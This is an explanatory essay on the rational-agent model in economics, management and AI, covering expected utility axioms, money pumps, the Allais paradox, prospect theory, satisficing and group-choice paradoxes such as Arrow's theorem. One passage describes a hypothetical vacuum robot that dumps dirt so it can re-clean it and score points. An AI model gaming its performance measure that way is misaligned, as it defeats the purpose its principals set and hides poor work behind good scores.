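# Rational-agent assumptions in AI and organisations, and the delegation of value-laden decisions

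## The rational-agent model in economics, management and AI

In the rational-agent model, a decision-maker has consistent preferences and coherent beliefs and always picks the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number representing how much the decision-maker wants an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists use the model to explain markets, management writers recommend it to executives, and AI researchers have used it to define what an intelligent machine should do. The model's ideal decision-maker is called *homo economicus*, or economic man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes this figure as someone who knows every option, foresees the consequences of each and can solve any optimisation problem needed to find the best one.

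No real person or firm fits that description. The model has survived partly because people use it for several purposes, and it can fail at one without failing at the others.

### A decision in numbers

For example, a caterer might have to choose between an outdoor pitch at a summer fair, a pitch in the hall, and staying at home. The outdoor pitch makes $5,000 if the day stays dry and loses $1,000 if it rains. The hall pitch makes $2,000 either way, and staying at home makes nothing. The caterer puts the chance of a dry day at 60%.

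On average the outdoor pitch earns 0.6 × $5,000 − 0.4 × $1,000 = $2,600, which is more than the hall earns. But a loss would hurt her badly, and average earnings don't reflect that. A utility function can, because it gives higher numbers to outcomes she prefers. The worst outcome (losing $1,000) gets 0 and the best (making $5,000) gets 1. The utility of $2,000 depends on which gamble between the best and worst outcomes she would consider exactly as good as a certain $2,000. If that gamble has a 70% chance of $5,000, then $2,000 has a utility of 0.7. In this example, the same procedure gives making nothing a utility of 0.3.

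| Option | Dry (60%) | Rain (40%) | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outdoor pitch | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Hall | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Stay at home | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The method of measuring a person's desires by the gambles they would accept goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015).

The 60% is her belief that the day will be dry. A rational agent revises such beliefs by Bayes' rule, which shifts probability towards whatever made the new evidence more likely. If forecasters predict a dry day before 90% of dry days and 30% of wet ones, a dry forecast raises her 60% to about 82% (0.54 divided by 0.66). The outdoor pitch now has an expected utility of 0.82, so she should switch to it.

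### The axioms and the theorem

Nothing so far explains why anyone should rank gambles by an average. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in 1944. They started from preferences alone and asked what conditions those would have to meet. Write A ≽ B when the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ~ B when the agent finds them equally good, and {pA, (1−p)C} for a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The conditions, or axioms, are these:

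- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Of any two options, the agent prefers one or holds the two exactly equal in value.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is some probability p for which {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B. The caterer's 70% was such a p.
- Independence: if A ≽ B, then {pA, (1−p)C} ≽ {pB, (1−p)C} for any C and any p. A part that two gambles share makes no difference to which of them the agent prefers.

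Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks every gamble L by

EU(L) = Σ pₖ · u(oₖ),

where the oₖ are the gamble's possible outcomes and the pₖ their probabilities. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures.

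The proof derives the numbers from the preferences, so an agent can satisfy the axioms without ever calculating anything. The axioms also do not restrict what the agent wants. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using theorems of this family to check and train AI systems, but warns that a system could satisfy every axiom while its beliefs and its utility function were both terrible.

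Von Neumann and Morgenstern also took the probabilities as given, as in a lottery. The statistician Leonard Savage removed that restriction in 1954. From a different set of axioms, he derived both a utility function and a probability function that represents the agent's own beliefs, so the caterer's 60% can be purely her own estimate.

Every axiom has its critics. Continuity implies that you would accept a gamble between gaining $10 and dying if the risk of death were small enough. Many people recoil from that, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory points out that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. Completeness faces a more serious objection, because some pairs of options seem to have no common measure.

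### The money pump

The usual argument for transitivity is that anyone who violates it can be led to pay money only to end up where they started. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells an example from 1955. A candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 a year. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. A dean who knows her preferences charges her $20 for each switch. After three switches, she has her original offer again and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the process.

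The candidate can avoid this by thinking ahead. Suppose she knows that exactly three offers are coming. At the third, she would pay to return to the full professorship, so accepting the second would lead her back there. She prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, so she turns the second offer down and stops. She has not been exploited, because she has paid $20 for a job she prefers to her original one.

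Gustafsson concedes that an agent with foresight can avoid the standard money pump, but argues that other sequences of offers exploit even an agent who thinks ahead. He thinks money pumps provide compelling arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and a nearly compelling one for continuity. His argument for transitivity relies on completeness, so a critic who rejects completeness can resist that argument too. As thought experiments, money pumps show what cyclic preferences would cost someone willing to trade on them, but they are not evidence of how often people have such preferences.

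### Describing, advising and building

An economist may use the rational-agent model to claim that people roughly maximise expected utility, or that they ought to. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment (2024)* treats these as different claims that need different evidence. A third use of the model is as a specification for building a machine.

The best-known defence of the rational-agent model as a description of behaviour came from the economist Milton Friedman in 1953. Friedman argued that a theory should be judged by whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose in hand, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof, even though the ball falls through air. An expert billiard player makes shots *as if* he knew the equations of motion. Friedman held that firms likewise behave as if they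 were maximising expected returns, because those that stray too far from doing so lose resources and eventually close. A manager may report setting prices by rule of thumb, and a billiard player may say that he "just figures it out", but on this view neither report is a counterexample.

This is a good defence of a limited claim. By Friedman's own account, the theorist must work out where the formula holds, since it fails badly for a feather. A second limit matters more once machines are involved. Friedman also suggested that leaves grow on a tree as if each one sought the most sunlight, which does not imply that a leaf wants anything. Similarly, a utility function justified only by its predictions need not describe what a person wants. But a system that estimates someone's utility function in order to act on their behalf needs the function to capture what that person actually cares about.

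An adviser, by contrast, treats a conflict between a choice and the axioms as a reason to reconsider the choice, not the axioms. Management research on AI contains very plain examples of this approach. One 2020 review of AI in strategic decisions recommends that the decision-maker assign each alternative a probability and a utility level and choose the one with the highest weighted value. Whether this is good advice for people with limited time is a separate question from whether the axioms are correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bounded rationality makes a comparison with arithmetic, where the standard axioms determine which sums are right but would be a poor way to teach children arithmetic.

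In AI, the standard definition of a rational agent comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the definition, under which a rational agent should always select the action it expects to maximise its "performance measure", given everything it has perceived so far and its built-in knowledge. Someone else has to supply the performance measure, and the definition does not require it to be a good one. Course notes from Simon Fraser University illustrate the danger with a vacuum-cleaning robot that scores points for the dirt it picks up. A clever enough robot could clean the floor, dump the dirt out and clean it again, and still be perfectly rational by this definition.

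In *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) coined the name *machina economicus* for the synthetic *homo economicus* that they said AI researchers aim to build. They thought such machines might respect the idealised assumptions of economics better than people do, in which case economists' theories of how to design markets and rules could suit machines better than humans. In an interview with Harvard's engineering school, Parkes said that economics and AI share the construct of rationality and a language of utility and probability.

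Large language models are first trained to predict text, without a built-in utility function. The rational-agent model returns at a later stage of training. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers collect people's preferences between outputs, turn them into a reward function and adjust the system to produce output that maximises the reward. Whether the resulting system behaves like a rational agent is an empirical question, and tests against the axioms have found both violations and improvement.

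### Herbert Simon's two fields

Management and AI describe decisions in overlapping ways, and Herbert Simon played a large part in the history of that overlap. He published *Administrative Behavior*, a founding work of organisation theory, in 1947. In 1956 he took part in the Dartmouth conference that gave artificial intelligence its name. He also built the General Problem Solver, one of the first AI programs, with Allen Newell.

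Meyer and Werner (2024), in *Making Choices Rational*, trace the same idea of a decision through Simon's work on organisations and his work on AI. In the organisational work, deciding means listing the alternative strategies, working out what follows from each and comparing the results. In the AI work, it means searching for a sequence of operations that leads from a starting state to a goal. Simon hoped to break an organisation's messy problems into well-defined ones that a program could help solve, and he thought that people or machines could carry out the same formal rules.

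Simon was also the model's most influential critic. He wanted to replace what he called the "global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing power real organisms have. He therefore proposed bounded rationality, which is decision-making under limits of time, information and computation, and satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Yet he saw these limits as something for organisations and computers to reduce, and Meyer and Werner argue that he never gave up the model's underlying premise. They read him as still assuming that individuals decide by calculating consequences, that decisions solve problems and lead to action, that efficiency is the criterion, and that a rational choice benefits whoever makes it.

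Meyer and Werner find these assumptions again in present-day sales material. One vendor, Peak AI, warned customers that human staff bring emotions, stress and more than 180 cognitive biases to their decisions, and offered its software as the remedy. Simon's programs ran on explicit rules and today's systems mostly learn from data, but the promise of more rational decisions is the same. Meyer and Werner picked Simon because he fits their thesis almost ideally, and a few advertisements and one case study cannot establish how far such ideas govern what organisations do. Their history does make it plausible that an AI tool can have a theory of decision-making built into it, and that managers are unlikely to question that theory because they learned the same one.

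### Decisions that turn on values

This hardly matters for the caterer, because the money and the tolerance for loss are hers, and once those are settled the decision depends only on the weather forecast. A value-laden decision is one that facts alone cannot settle, because it trades off things people care about and may rank differently.

A foundation might have to choose between paying for two more people to learn to read and paying for two more people to reach the age of sixty, an example based on a comparison in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory. Even with perfect forecasts of both programmes, the foundation's trustees could disagree about which to fund without any of them making a mistake.

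The health insurer in Meyer and Werner's case study is closer to the border between factual and value-laden decisions. Its clerks decide whether the policy covers a claim. The company is introducing an AI system that checks invoices against its contract with the doctors' association, although clerks still do much of the checking. Most of this is a matter of fact, such as whether the contract covers a treatment. But paperwork arrives incomplete, doctors use different terms for the same thing, and clerks make judgment calls. A team leader said that with the new system clerks need to review information only when the software flags a problem. Somebody has to decide how readily it does so, and that is a choice about values, though it can easily be mistaken for a technical setting. A strict setting makes sick people wait for their money, while a lax one pays out claims that other policyholders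 will fund.

When an organisation delegates a value-laden decision, it becomes what lawyers call a principal. In the legal definition that Desai and Riedl quote, an agent acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. The textbook's rational agent has a performance measure but no principal, and Desai and Riedl find that computer science's account of agents omits the duty of loyalty that a human agent owes. The principal therefore has to convey everything it cares about to the machine through the performance measure.

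### Five assumptions

For the measure to do that job, five things would have to be true.

1. The principal has consistent preferences. The axioms apply to preferences at a single moment, so people who change their minds between Monday and Friday violate none of them. People whose ranking of two options depends on an irrelevant third part of a gamble do.

2. Computation is unlimited. Savage himself saw the difficulty: someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to work the digit out in order to comply fully with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

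3. There is one decision-maker. Utilities have no common unit across people. The caterer and a business partner might both put $2,000 at 0.7 on their own scales, while for her the scale runs from ruin to triumph and for him from bad to slightly less bad. The axioms provide no way to add the two.

4. Choices reveal values. Economists call the method of reading what someone wants from what they choose revealed preference. It makes completeness true almost by definition, since people always end up choosing something, even when they have no view about which option is better. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and let preferences stand in for them. They gathered the papers by following citations to four works on training AI, chiefly from human feedback, which probably tilted the sample that way, but those works are among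 the most influential in the field.

5. All values fit on one scale. Philosophers call this view monism, and its opponents, the pluralists, hold that love, knowledge and justice are each good in their own right. A utility function can represent a pluralist's preferences too, provided the pluralist can rank every mixture of those goods against every other, down to how many readers are worth one sixtieth birthday.

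## How people's choices depart from the model

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices between gambles that many people make in a way no utility function allows. Allais used them to argue about what a rational person may prefer, but since the late 1970s economists have mostly used them as evidence of what people do prefer. In that role they have become the best-known counterexample to the independence axiom.

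### The Allais paradox

Suppose someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets, and your prize depends on the number. You choose between A and B, and then, separately, between C and D.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

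Many people choose A because it makes them rich for certain. They then choose D, because an 11% chance and a 10% chance feel about the same and $5 million is a lot more than $1 million.

To see the trouble, try to find a utility function that fits. The zero point and the unit are free, so give nothing a utility of 0 and $1 million a utility of 1, and write r for the utility of $5 million. Choosing A over B then means

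1 > 0.10r + 0.89, so r < 1.1.

Choosing D over C means

0.10r > 0.11, so r > 1.1.

No value of r satisfies both conditions. Caution can't explain the pattern, since a very cautious person with an r of 1.05 should choose A and C, and a bolder one with an r of 2 should choose B and D. As the last column of the table shows, A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. Without that column the two choices are identical, so anyone who switches is responding to a payoff that both options in each choice share.

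Professionals also depart from the model. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) offered 156 money managers bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index, without stating any probabilities. One option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $75,000 if the index gained more than 35 points, nothing if it gained between 30 and 35, and $25,000 otherwise. Most managers (68%) chose the sure $25,000. When both options were changed to pay nothing for a gain below 30 points, but were otherwise unchanged, 77% chose the option that could pay $75,000. Over half (53%) made both choices.

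### Prospect theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had already reported a different kind of reversal in 1979. They asked 70 people to imagine receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds on top of whatever they owned, then choosing between a sure 500 more and a coin flip for 1,000 more or nothing. Of these, 84% took the sure 500. A separate group of 68 imagined receiving 2,000 pounds, then choosing between a sure loss of 500 and a coin flip between losing 1,000 and losing nothing. In this group, 69% chose the coin flip. A typical family at the time took home about 3,000 pounds a month.

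In both versions, the safe option leaves you 1,500 richer, and the coin flip leaves you either 1,000 or 2,000 richer. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) give language models the same pair of problems and call switching between the two options a clear violation of expected utility. That is slightly too strong, because the axioms don't specify what counts as an outcome. But the switch does rule out any utility function that depends only on how much people end up with, and economists normally use such a function when they apply the theory.

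Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, makes two changes. People value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and they multiply those values by decision weights instead of probabilities. In the 1992 version the value of a gain or loss x is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses,

and the weight of a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

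The numbers are median estimates from 25 graduate students. The exponent of 0.88 means each extra dollar matters a little less than the last. The factor of 2.25 means a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. The weighting function overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and large ones.

The formulas reproduce the switch in the paired gambles. A sure gain of 500 is worth 500^0.88, or about 237. A gain of 1,000 is worth about 437, but a 50% chance of a gain has a weight of only 0.42, so the coin flip is worth about 184, less than the sure gain. On the loss side, the sure 500 is worth −2.25 × 237, or about −534. A 50% chance of a loss has a weight of 0.454, so the coin flip is worth −2.25 × 0.454 × 437, or about −446, which is less bad. The 2.25 multiplies both losses, so it does not affect this comparison, but it matters when a gamble mixes gains with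 losses. For example, the students wanted a median of $202 on the winning side before they would accept an even chance of losing $100.

With chances of 50% or more, the students gambled in 10% of choices about gains and 87% of choices about losses. With chances of 10% or less, the pattern reversed, and they gambled in 78% of choices about gains but only 20% of choices about losses. This preference at small probabilities would fit a person who buys both lottery tickets and insurance.

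Prospect theory can also accommodate Allais's choices. Raising a chance of winning from 99% to 100% adds about 0.088 to its weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds about 0.009. Expected utility required r to be both below and above 1.1, but with these weights a person can choose both A and D for any r between about 1.05 and 1.47. However, the 0.88 exponent makes r about 4.1, so the fitted formula predicts that people would turn down the certain million. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the exponent from gambles over a few hundred dollars. To fit Allais's choices, the theory needs a value function that flattens much more at very large sums.

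### How well the evidence holds up

In 2020, a research team repeated 17 of the 1979 paper's 20 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. Sixteen of those questions had originally produced a clear majority, and the pooled answers favoured the same option on 15 of them. Of 13 comparisons between questions, 12 came out as prospect theory predicts, though 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979. Framing effects, such as the switch between the paired gambles, appeared in every country. The evidence was weakest for the claim that people's risk preferences reverse when gains become losses. In the comparison that failed, respondents split almost evenly on both questions, so there was no preference to reverse.

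The team calculated that prospect theory could account for 91% of the choices and expected utility for about 44%. Part of this gap arises because prospect theory allows more combinations of answers. A pair of two-way choices has four possible combinations, of which prospect theory allows three and expected utility two, so random answers would score about 75% and 50%. Even so, people's choices fitted expected utility less well than random answers would have, though Kahneman and Tversky had picked the questions to elicit choices that violate it.

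Whether the Allais paradox appears depends a good deal on the design of the experiment. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reviewed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the finding "fragile". It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical and when the middle prize is close to the top one. Tversky and Kahneman had maintained that every major violation also occurred with real money, so hypothetical stakes cannot be the whole explanation.

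Researchers have argued most about the closely related common ratio effect. In 1979, 80% of Kahneman and Tversky's participants preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second problem is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so someone who maximises expected utility should favour the same prize both times. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025) examined 143 versions of this experiment with 14,909 observations, and again found that the design systematically affected the result.

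In 2024 McGranaghan and colleagues raised the more basic objection that careless errors will sway more answers in the second problem, because dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. Those errors alone might explain a drop from, say, 80% choosing the safer option in the first problem to 60% in the second. When the researchers instead asked people to put a money value on the gambles, they found no systematic effect.

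Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, answer that errors of this kind can shrink a majority towards 50% but cannot reverse it. They therefore count an experiment as showing the effect only if most people choose the safer option at full odds and most choose the riskier one at reduced odds. By that count, 41% of the 143 designs show the effect and 7% show its reverse. Expected utility can still explain those majorities if people are assumed to choose carefully in one problem and at random in the other, but allowing that assumption makes the theory almost impossible to refute. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 experiments on people who follow prospect theory, a test that allowed it detected the violation in only three, while their own test detected it in 9,727.

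But in McGranaghan and colleagues' experiments, even the stricter test found the effect in only 10% of cases, and the opposite effect equally often. The choice of gambles probably explains much of this. Echenique and Tserenjigmid tested one set of prospect-theory preferences on 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Only 383 produced a reversal, and in all of those the sure payment was within 20% of the gamble's average payoff. So even people who don't follow expected utility will appear to follow it in most choices, and will depart from it when the options are close in value.

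A much broader sample of gambles supports the same conclusion. To build the choices13k dataset, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, 2021) recruited people online to choose between pairs of gambles and paid them according to one random choice. The dataset has 13,006 problems, each answered five times by at least 15 people, according to Liu, Geng and colleagues (*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, 2025), who used it to check language models' predictions of people's choices. The largest earlier collection had fewer than 300 problems.

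Peterson and colleagues analysed 9,831 of the problems. They used neural networks to learn the best possible version of each theory. For expected utility, for instance, the networks could learn a utility function of any shape. The researchers then tested each learned version on problems the networks had not seen.

| Theory | Problems where it predicted the majority's choice |
| --- | --- |
| Expected utility | 81.4% |
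| Prospect theory | 82.3% |
| Mixture of classic theories | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.8% |

Expected utility does fairly well on this measure, and prospect theory improves on it by less than a percentage point. The largest improvement came from letting the network value a gamble differently depending on the other gamble on offer, which neither theory allows. Peterson and colleagues' mixture model achieves most of this improvement by switching between two utility functions and two probability-weighting functions depending on the problem. One pair resembles classic expected utility, and the other, like prospect theory, includes loss aversion and overweights small probabilities.

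The networks may have partly learned participants' inattention. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, trained a network on laboratory choices and found that its error was about five times as large on choices13k, which was collected online, as on new laboratory data. The online participants split more evenly between gambles, even when one was plainly better. The assumption that some of them guessed and the rest chose more erratically than people in a laboratory accounted for over half of the difference.

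### Choosing by rule

In prospect theory, people still multiply and add, but they might instead follow short rules. Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed one such rule, the priority heuristic, in 2006. For gains, a person using it first compares the worst outcomes and, if they differ by at least a tenth of the top prize, takes the option with the better one. If they don't, the person compares the chances of those worst outcomes and, if these differ by at least ten percentage points, takes the option with the lower chance. Otherwise, the person takes the option with the bigger top prize. Following this rule produces the Allais paradox without any weighing. In Allais's first choice, the worst outcomes are $1 million and nothing, so the person picks A at the first step. In the second, both options can pay nothing, with chances of 89% and 90%, so the person goes on to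 compare the top prizes and picks D.

Rules such as choosing by the most likely payoff explain some behaviour, but not much. Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, looked for such rules in the choices of 686 people who had each made at least 400 decisions. For about 62% of them, a few rules covered more of the choices than a fitted version of prospect theory predicts they would. The most useful rule was to choose by the payoff comparison with the sharpest contrast. The next most useful were choosing by the most likely payoff and avoiding the largest possible regret. The average excess in coverage was only 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was smaller in two other datasets.

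In lottery experiments, people can see all their options from the start. Herbert Simon was more interested in people who have to search for theirs. In 1955 he described a procedure for such cases, which he soon named satisficing. A caterer who needs a used van, for example, decides what would be good enough and buys the first van that meets that standard.

1. She sets an aspiration level, which is a standard for what will do: at most $9,000 and under 80,000 miles.
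2. She looks at vans one at a time, in whatever order they come up.
3. She buys the first one that meets the standard and stops looking. If the third van costs $8,900 and has done 75,000 miles, she never sees the fourth, which is cheaper and newer.
4. If van after van fails, she lowers the standard. If the first few all pass easily, she raises it.

The last step keeps the caterer from searching forever, and from settling for too little when the market is good. She never has to decide how many miles are worth a dollar, because each requirement has its own threshold. She also doesn't need probabilities or a complete ranking of vans.

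The economists Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin tested the idea in 2011. Participants chose among sums of money written out in words as strings of additions and subtractions, and the researchers tracked each person's provisional choice over time. Most people moved from worse options to better ones, and tended to stop once they found one above a fairly steady level.

An optimiser may behave in exactly the same way, though. Suppose that vans vary evenly in quality from 0 to 100 and that the caterer considers the trouble of each viewing equivalent to losing 2 points of quality. With a van of quality t in hand, another viewing improves on it by an average of (100 − t)²/200 points. That equals 2 when t is 80, so the best policy is to take the first van that scores 80 or more. This threshold is also an aspiration level, but the optimiser has calculated it from knowledge of how good vans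 generally are and what her time is worth, whereas Simon's buyer starts with a guess and corrects it through experience.

### Are the departures mistakes?

When Allais presented his gambles to Leonard Savage, Savage chose A and D, which contradicted his own theory. Savage later laid the options out as numbered tickets, as in the table above, and saw that the last column should not affect his choices. He changed D to C and wrote that he had corrected an error.

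In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky showed students an argument for Savage's axiom, and the students were no less likely to make Allais's choices afterwards. A 2022 experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck found more support for Savage's view. Participants first said which axioms they wanted their choices to obey and then chose between lotteries. When the two conflicted, many revised their choices to fit the axioms. It seems fair to call their original choices mistakes, since they had accepted the axioms themselves. The word is harder to apply to the choices of someone who understands the axiom and rejects it.

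In their research on heuristics and biases, Kahneman and Tversky argued that people judge by mental shortcuts that usually work but lead to predictable errors. In a famous example from 1983, they described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. The second cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. They had apparently judged by how well each description suited her.

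Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, disputed both the Linda example and the standard used to judge people's answers. Far fewer people make the error when asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Gigerenzer took this to show that people reason well about frequencies and that "probable" has everyday meanings besides the mathematical one. Kahneman and Tversky replied that they had themselves reported the effect of frequencies, and that other biases persist when the wording is changed.

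Gigerenzer argued more broadly that a rule should be judged by how well it works in the environment where it is used, and that simple rules can outperform complicated ones by that standard. Take-the-best is a rule for deciding, for example, which of two cities has more inhabitants. It goes through clues in order of reliability, such as whether a city is the capital or has a top-division football team, stops at the first clue that separates the cities, and ignores the rest. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared it on 20 real-world problems with multiple regression, which weighs every clue. Regression was more accurate on the data used for fitting (77% to 75%), but take-the-best was more accurate on new cases (71% to 68%).

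Statisticians have a standard explanation for such results. A method's expected squared error on new cases is the sum of three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the error from a method being too simple for the problem, and variance is the error from its conclusions shifting with the sample it learned from. Regression has less bias, but it must estimate many weights, and with few examples it partly fits chance patterns in the data. Investors face the same problem. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal found in 2009 that none of 14 methods for optimising a portfolio consistently beat dividing the money equally. They estimated that the classic method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat an equal split across 25 assets.

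This is a strong case against assuming that more calculation means better decisions, and it applies to computers as much as to people. But the advantage of calculating less shrinks as data accumulate. Peterson and colleagues found this pattern in theories of choice, where the models researchers had devised did best on small datasets and flexible networks overtook them on large ones. The argument also does little to defend the choices Allais described, because the probabilities are given, which leaves nothing to estimate and no sample to overfit.

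Resource rationality is an attempt to keep the idea of an optimum while accounting for Simon's limits. As the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths define it, a resource-rational mind uses whichever of its available procedures gives the highest expected utility after subtracting the effort of thinking. Suppose you are choosing between two restaurants by imagining evenings at each, and every imagined comparison has a 70% chance of favouring the better one. Taking the majority of three comparisons raises your chance of choosing well to 78%, and taking the majority of five raises it to 84%. Suppose also that the better restaurant is worth $10 more to you. If avoiding the effort of each comparison is worth 30 cents to you, it is best to make three. If it is worth 50 cents, it is best to make only one, so a snap judgment that looks lazy may be the best use of a limited mind.

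Critics object that an observer who is free to choose the cost afterwards can call almost any behaviour optimal, so the theory rules out very little. In the example, stopping after three comparisons is optimal at any cost between about 26 and 42 cents, stopping after one is optimal between about 42 cents and $2, and picking at random is optimal above $2. Lieder, Griffiths and others have tried to meet the objection by setting the costs themselves. In experiments on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to a starting number, they varied the cost of time and the cost of errors. People stayed closer to the starting number when time was expensive and moved further from it when errors were. Because this prediction could have failed, the experiments test the theory in a way that inferring the cost from the behaviour does not.

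All of these views treat an inconsistent choice as a sign of limits, whether or not they excuse it. The economist Amartya Sen showed that a choice can break a consistency condition for other reasons. A guest sees two equal slices of cake on a plate and takes one. On another evening only one slice is left, and she takes nothing because it is rude to take the last piece. Her choices violate contraction consistency, the condition that whatever you choose from a larger menu, you should still choose from a smaller one that contains it. No utility function over "a slice" and "nothing" fits her choices, since a slice would have to be better than nothing on the first evening and worse on the second. The inconsistency comes from her caring about manners as well as cake, not from miscalculation or lack of time.

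Defenders of the model can reply that the guest faces different options on the two evenings, because taking a slice and taking the last slice are different outcomes. If each has its own utility, the inconsistency disappears. The same reply can make Allais's choices consistent with the model, since ending up with nothing may be much worse after refusing a certain million than after a long shot. If nothing has a utility of −5 in the first case and 0 in the second, and $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 1.5, then option B has an expected utility of 0.99, just below A's 1, while D still beats C by 0.15 to 0.11.

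If outcomes can be redescribed without limit, no choice could ever violate the axioms. The philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes should count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Politeness probably makes that kind of difference, while the colour of the plate probably doesn't. But somebody has to judge which differences are worth caring about before anyone can check whether the guest is consistent, and they can't make that judgement just from a list of what she ate.

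## How organisations make decisions

A company's board can make inconsistent decisions even if every director has the consistent preferences that the rational-agent model requires, because a rule for combining consistent preferences can produce an inconsistent result.

### Consistent members, inconsistent group

Three directors can spend a surplus on higher wages, a second site or a dividend. They rank the options like this:

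| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Wages | Site | Dividend |
| Ben | Site | Dividend | Wages |
| Cara | Dividend | Wages | Site |

The board votes on two options at a time. Ana and Cara prefer wages to the site, Ana and Ben prefer the site to the dividend, and Ben and Cara prefer the dividend to wages. Each director's ranking is transitive, but the majority's preferences are circular, like those of the job candidate in the money pump. The option left out of the first vote always beats the winner of that vote, so the chair can decide the outcome by choosing the order of the votes.

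Such cycles need not be common. If each of three voters is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, a cycle occurs in one vote out of 18 on average. Cycles cannot occur if the options lie along a line, such as budgets ordered by size, and each director likes an option less the further it is from their ideal. But wages, a site and a dividend differ in kind and have no obvious order.

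In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty extends well beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive group ranking. He required that the group prefer A to B whenever every member does, and that its ranking of A and B depend only on how the members rank those two options. The only rules that satisfy both conditions follow the preferences of a single member, whatever the others want.

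A board that ranks its options by points has to give up the rule that its preference between two options depends only on how its directors rank those two. Suppose a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, so that all three options tie on three. Ben then turns against the dividend and moves it from second place to last. He still prefers the site to wages, but wages now have four points and the site has three. The board therefore prefers wages to the site, although no director has changed his or her mind about the two.

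Groups can have the same trouble with beliefs. For example, a three-member panel might hear appeals at a health insurer. The insurer must pay if the treatment was medically necessary and the contract covers it, but not otherwise.

| Member | Necessary? | Covered? | Pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

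A panel reviewing a patient's insurance claim can find, by majority vote, that the claim meets both conditions for payment and yet that the insurer should not pay it, even though every member reasons correctly. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that no procedure can always avoid it while accepting any consistent set of individual judgements, giving each member an equal say and treating every question alike. The outcome therefore depends on which of two defensible procedures the panel uses. The patient wins if members vote only on the two conditions and let the verdict follow, but loses if they vote only on the verdict.

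Other committees give each member a veto. Suppose a company can launch a product now or test it first. The sales director prefers to launch, the safety director prefers to test, and the company changes its plans only if both agree. The committee then prefers X to Y only when every member does:

X ≻ Y if and only if uᵢ(X) > uᵢ(Y) for every member i.

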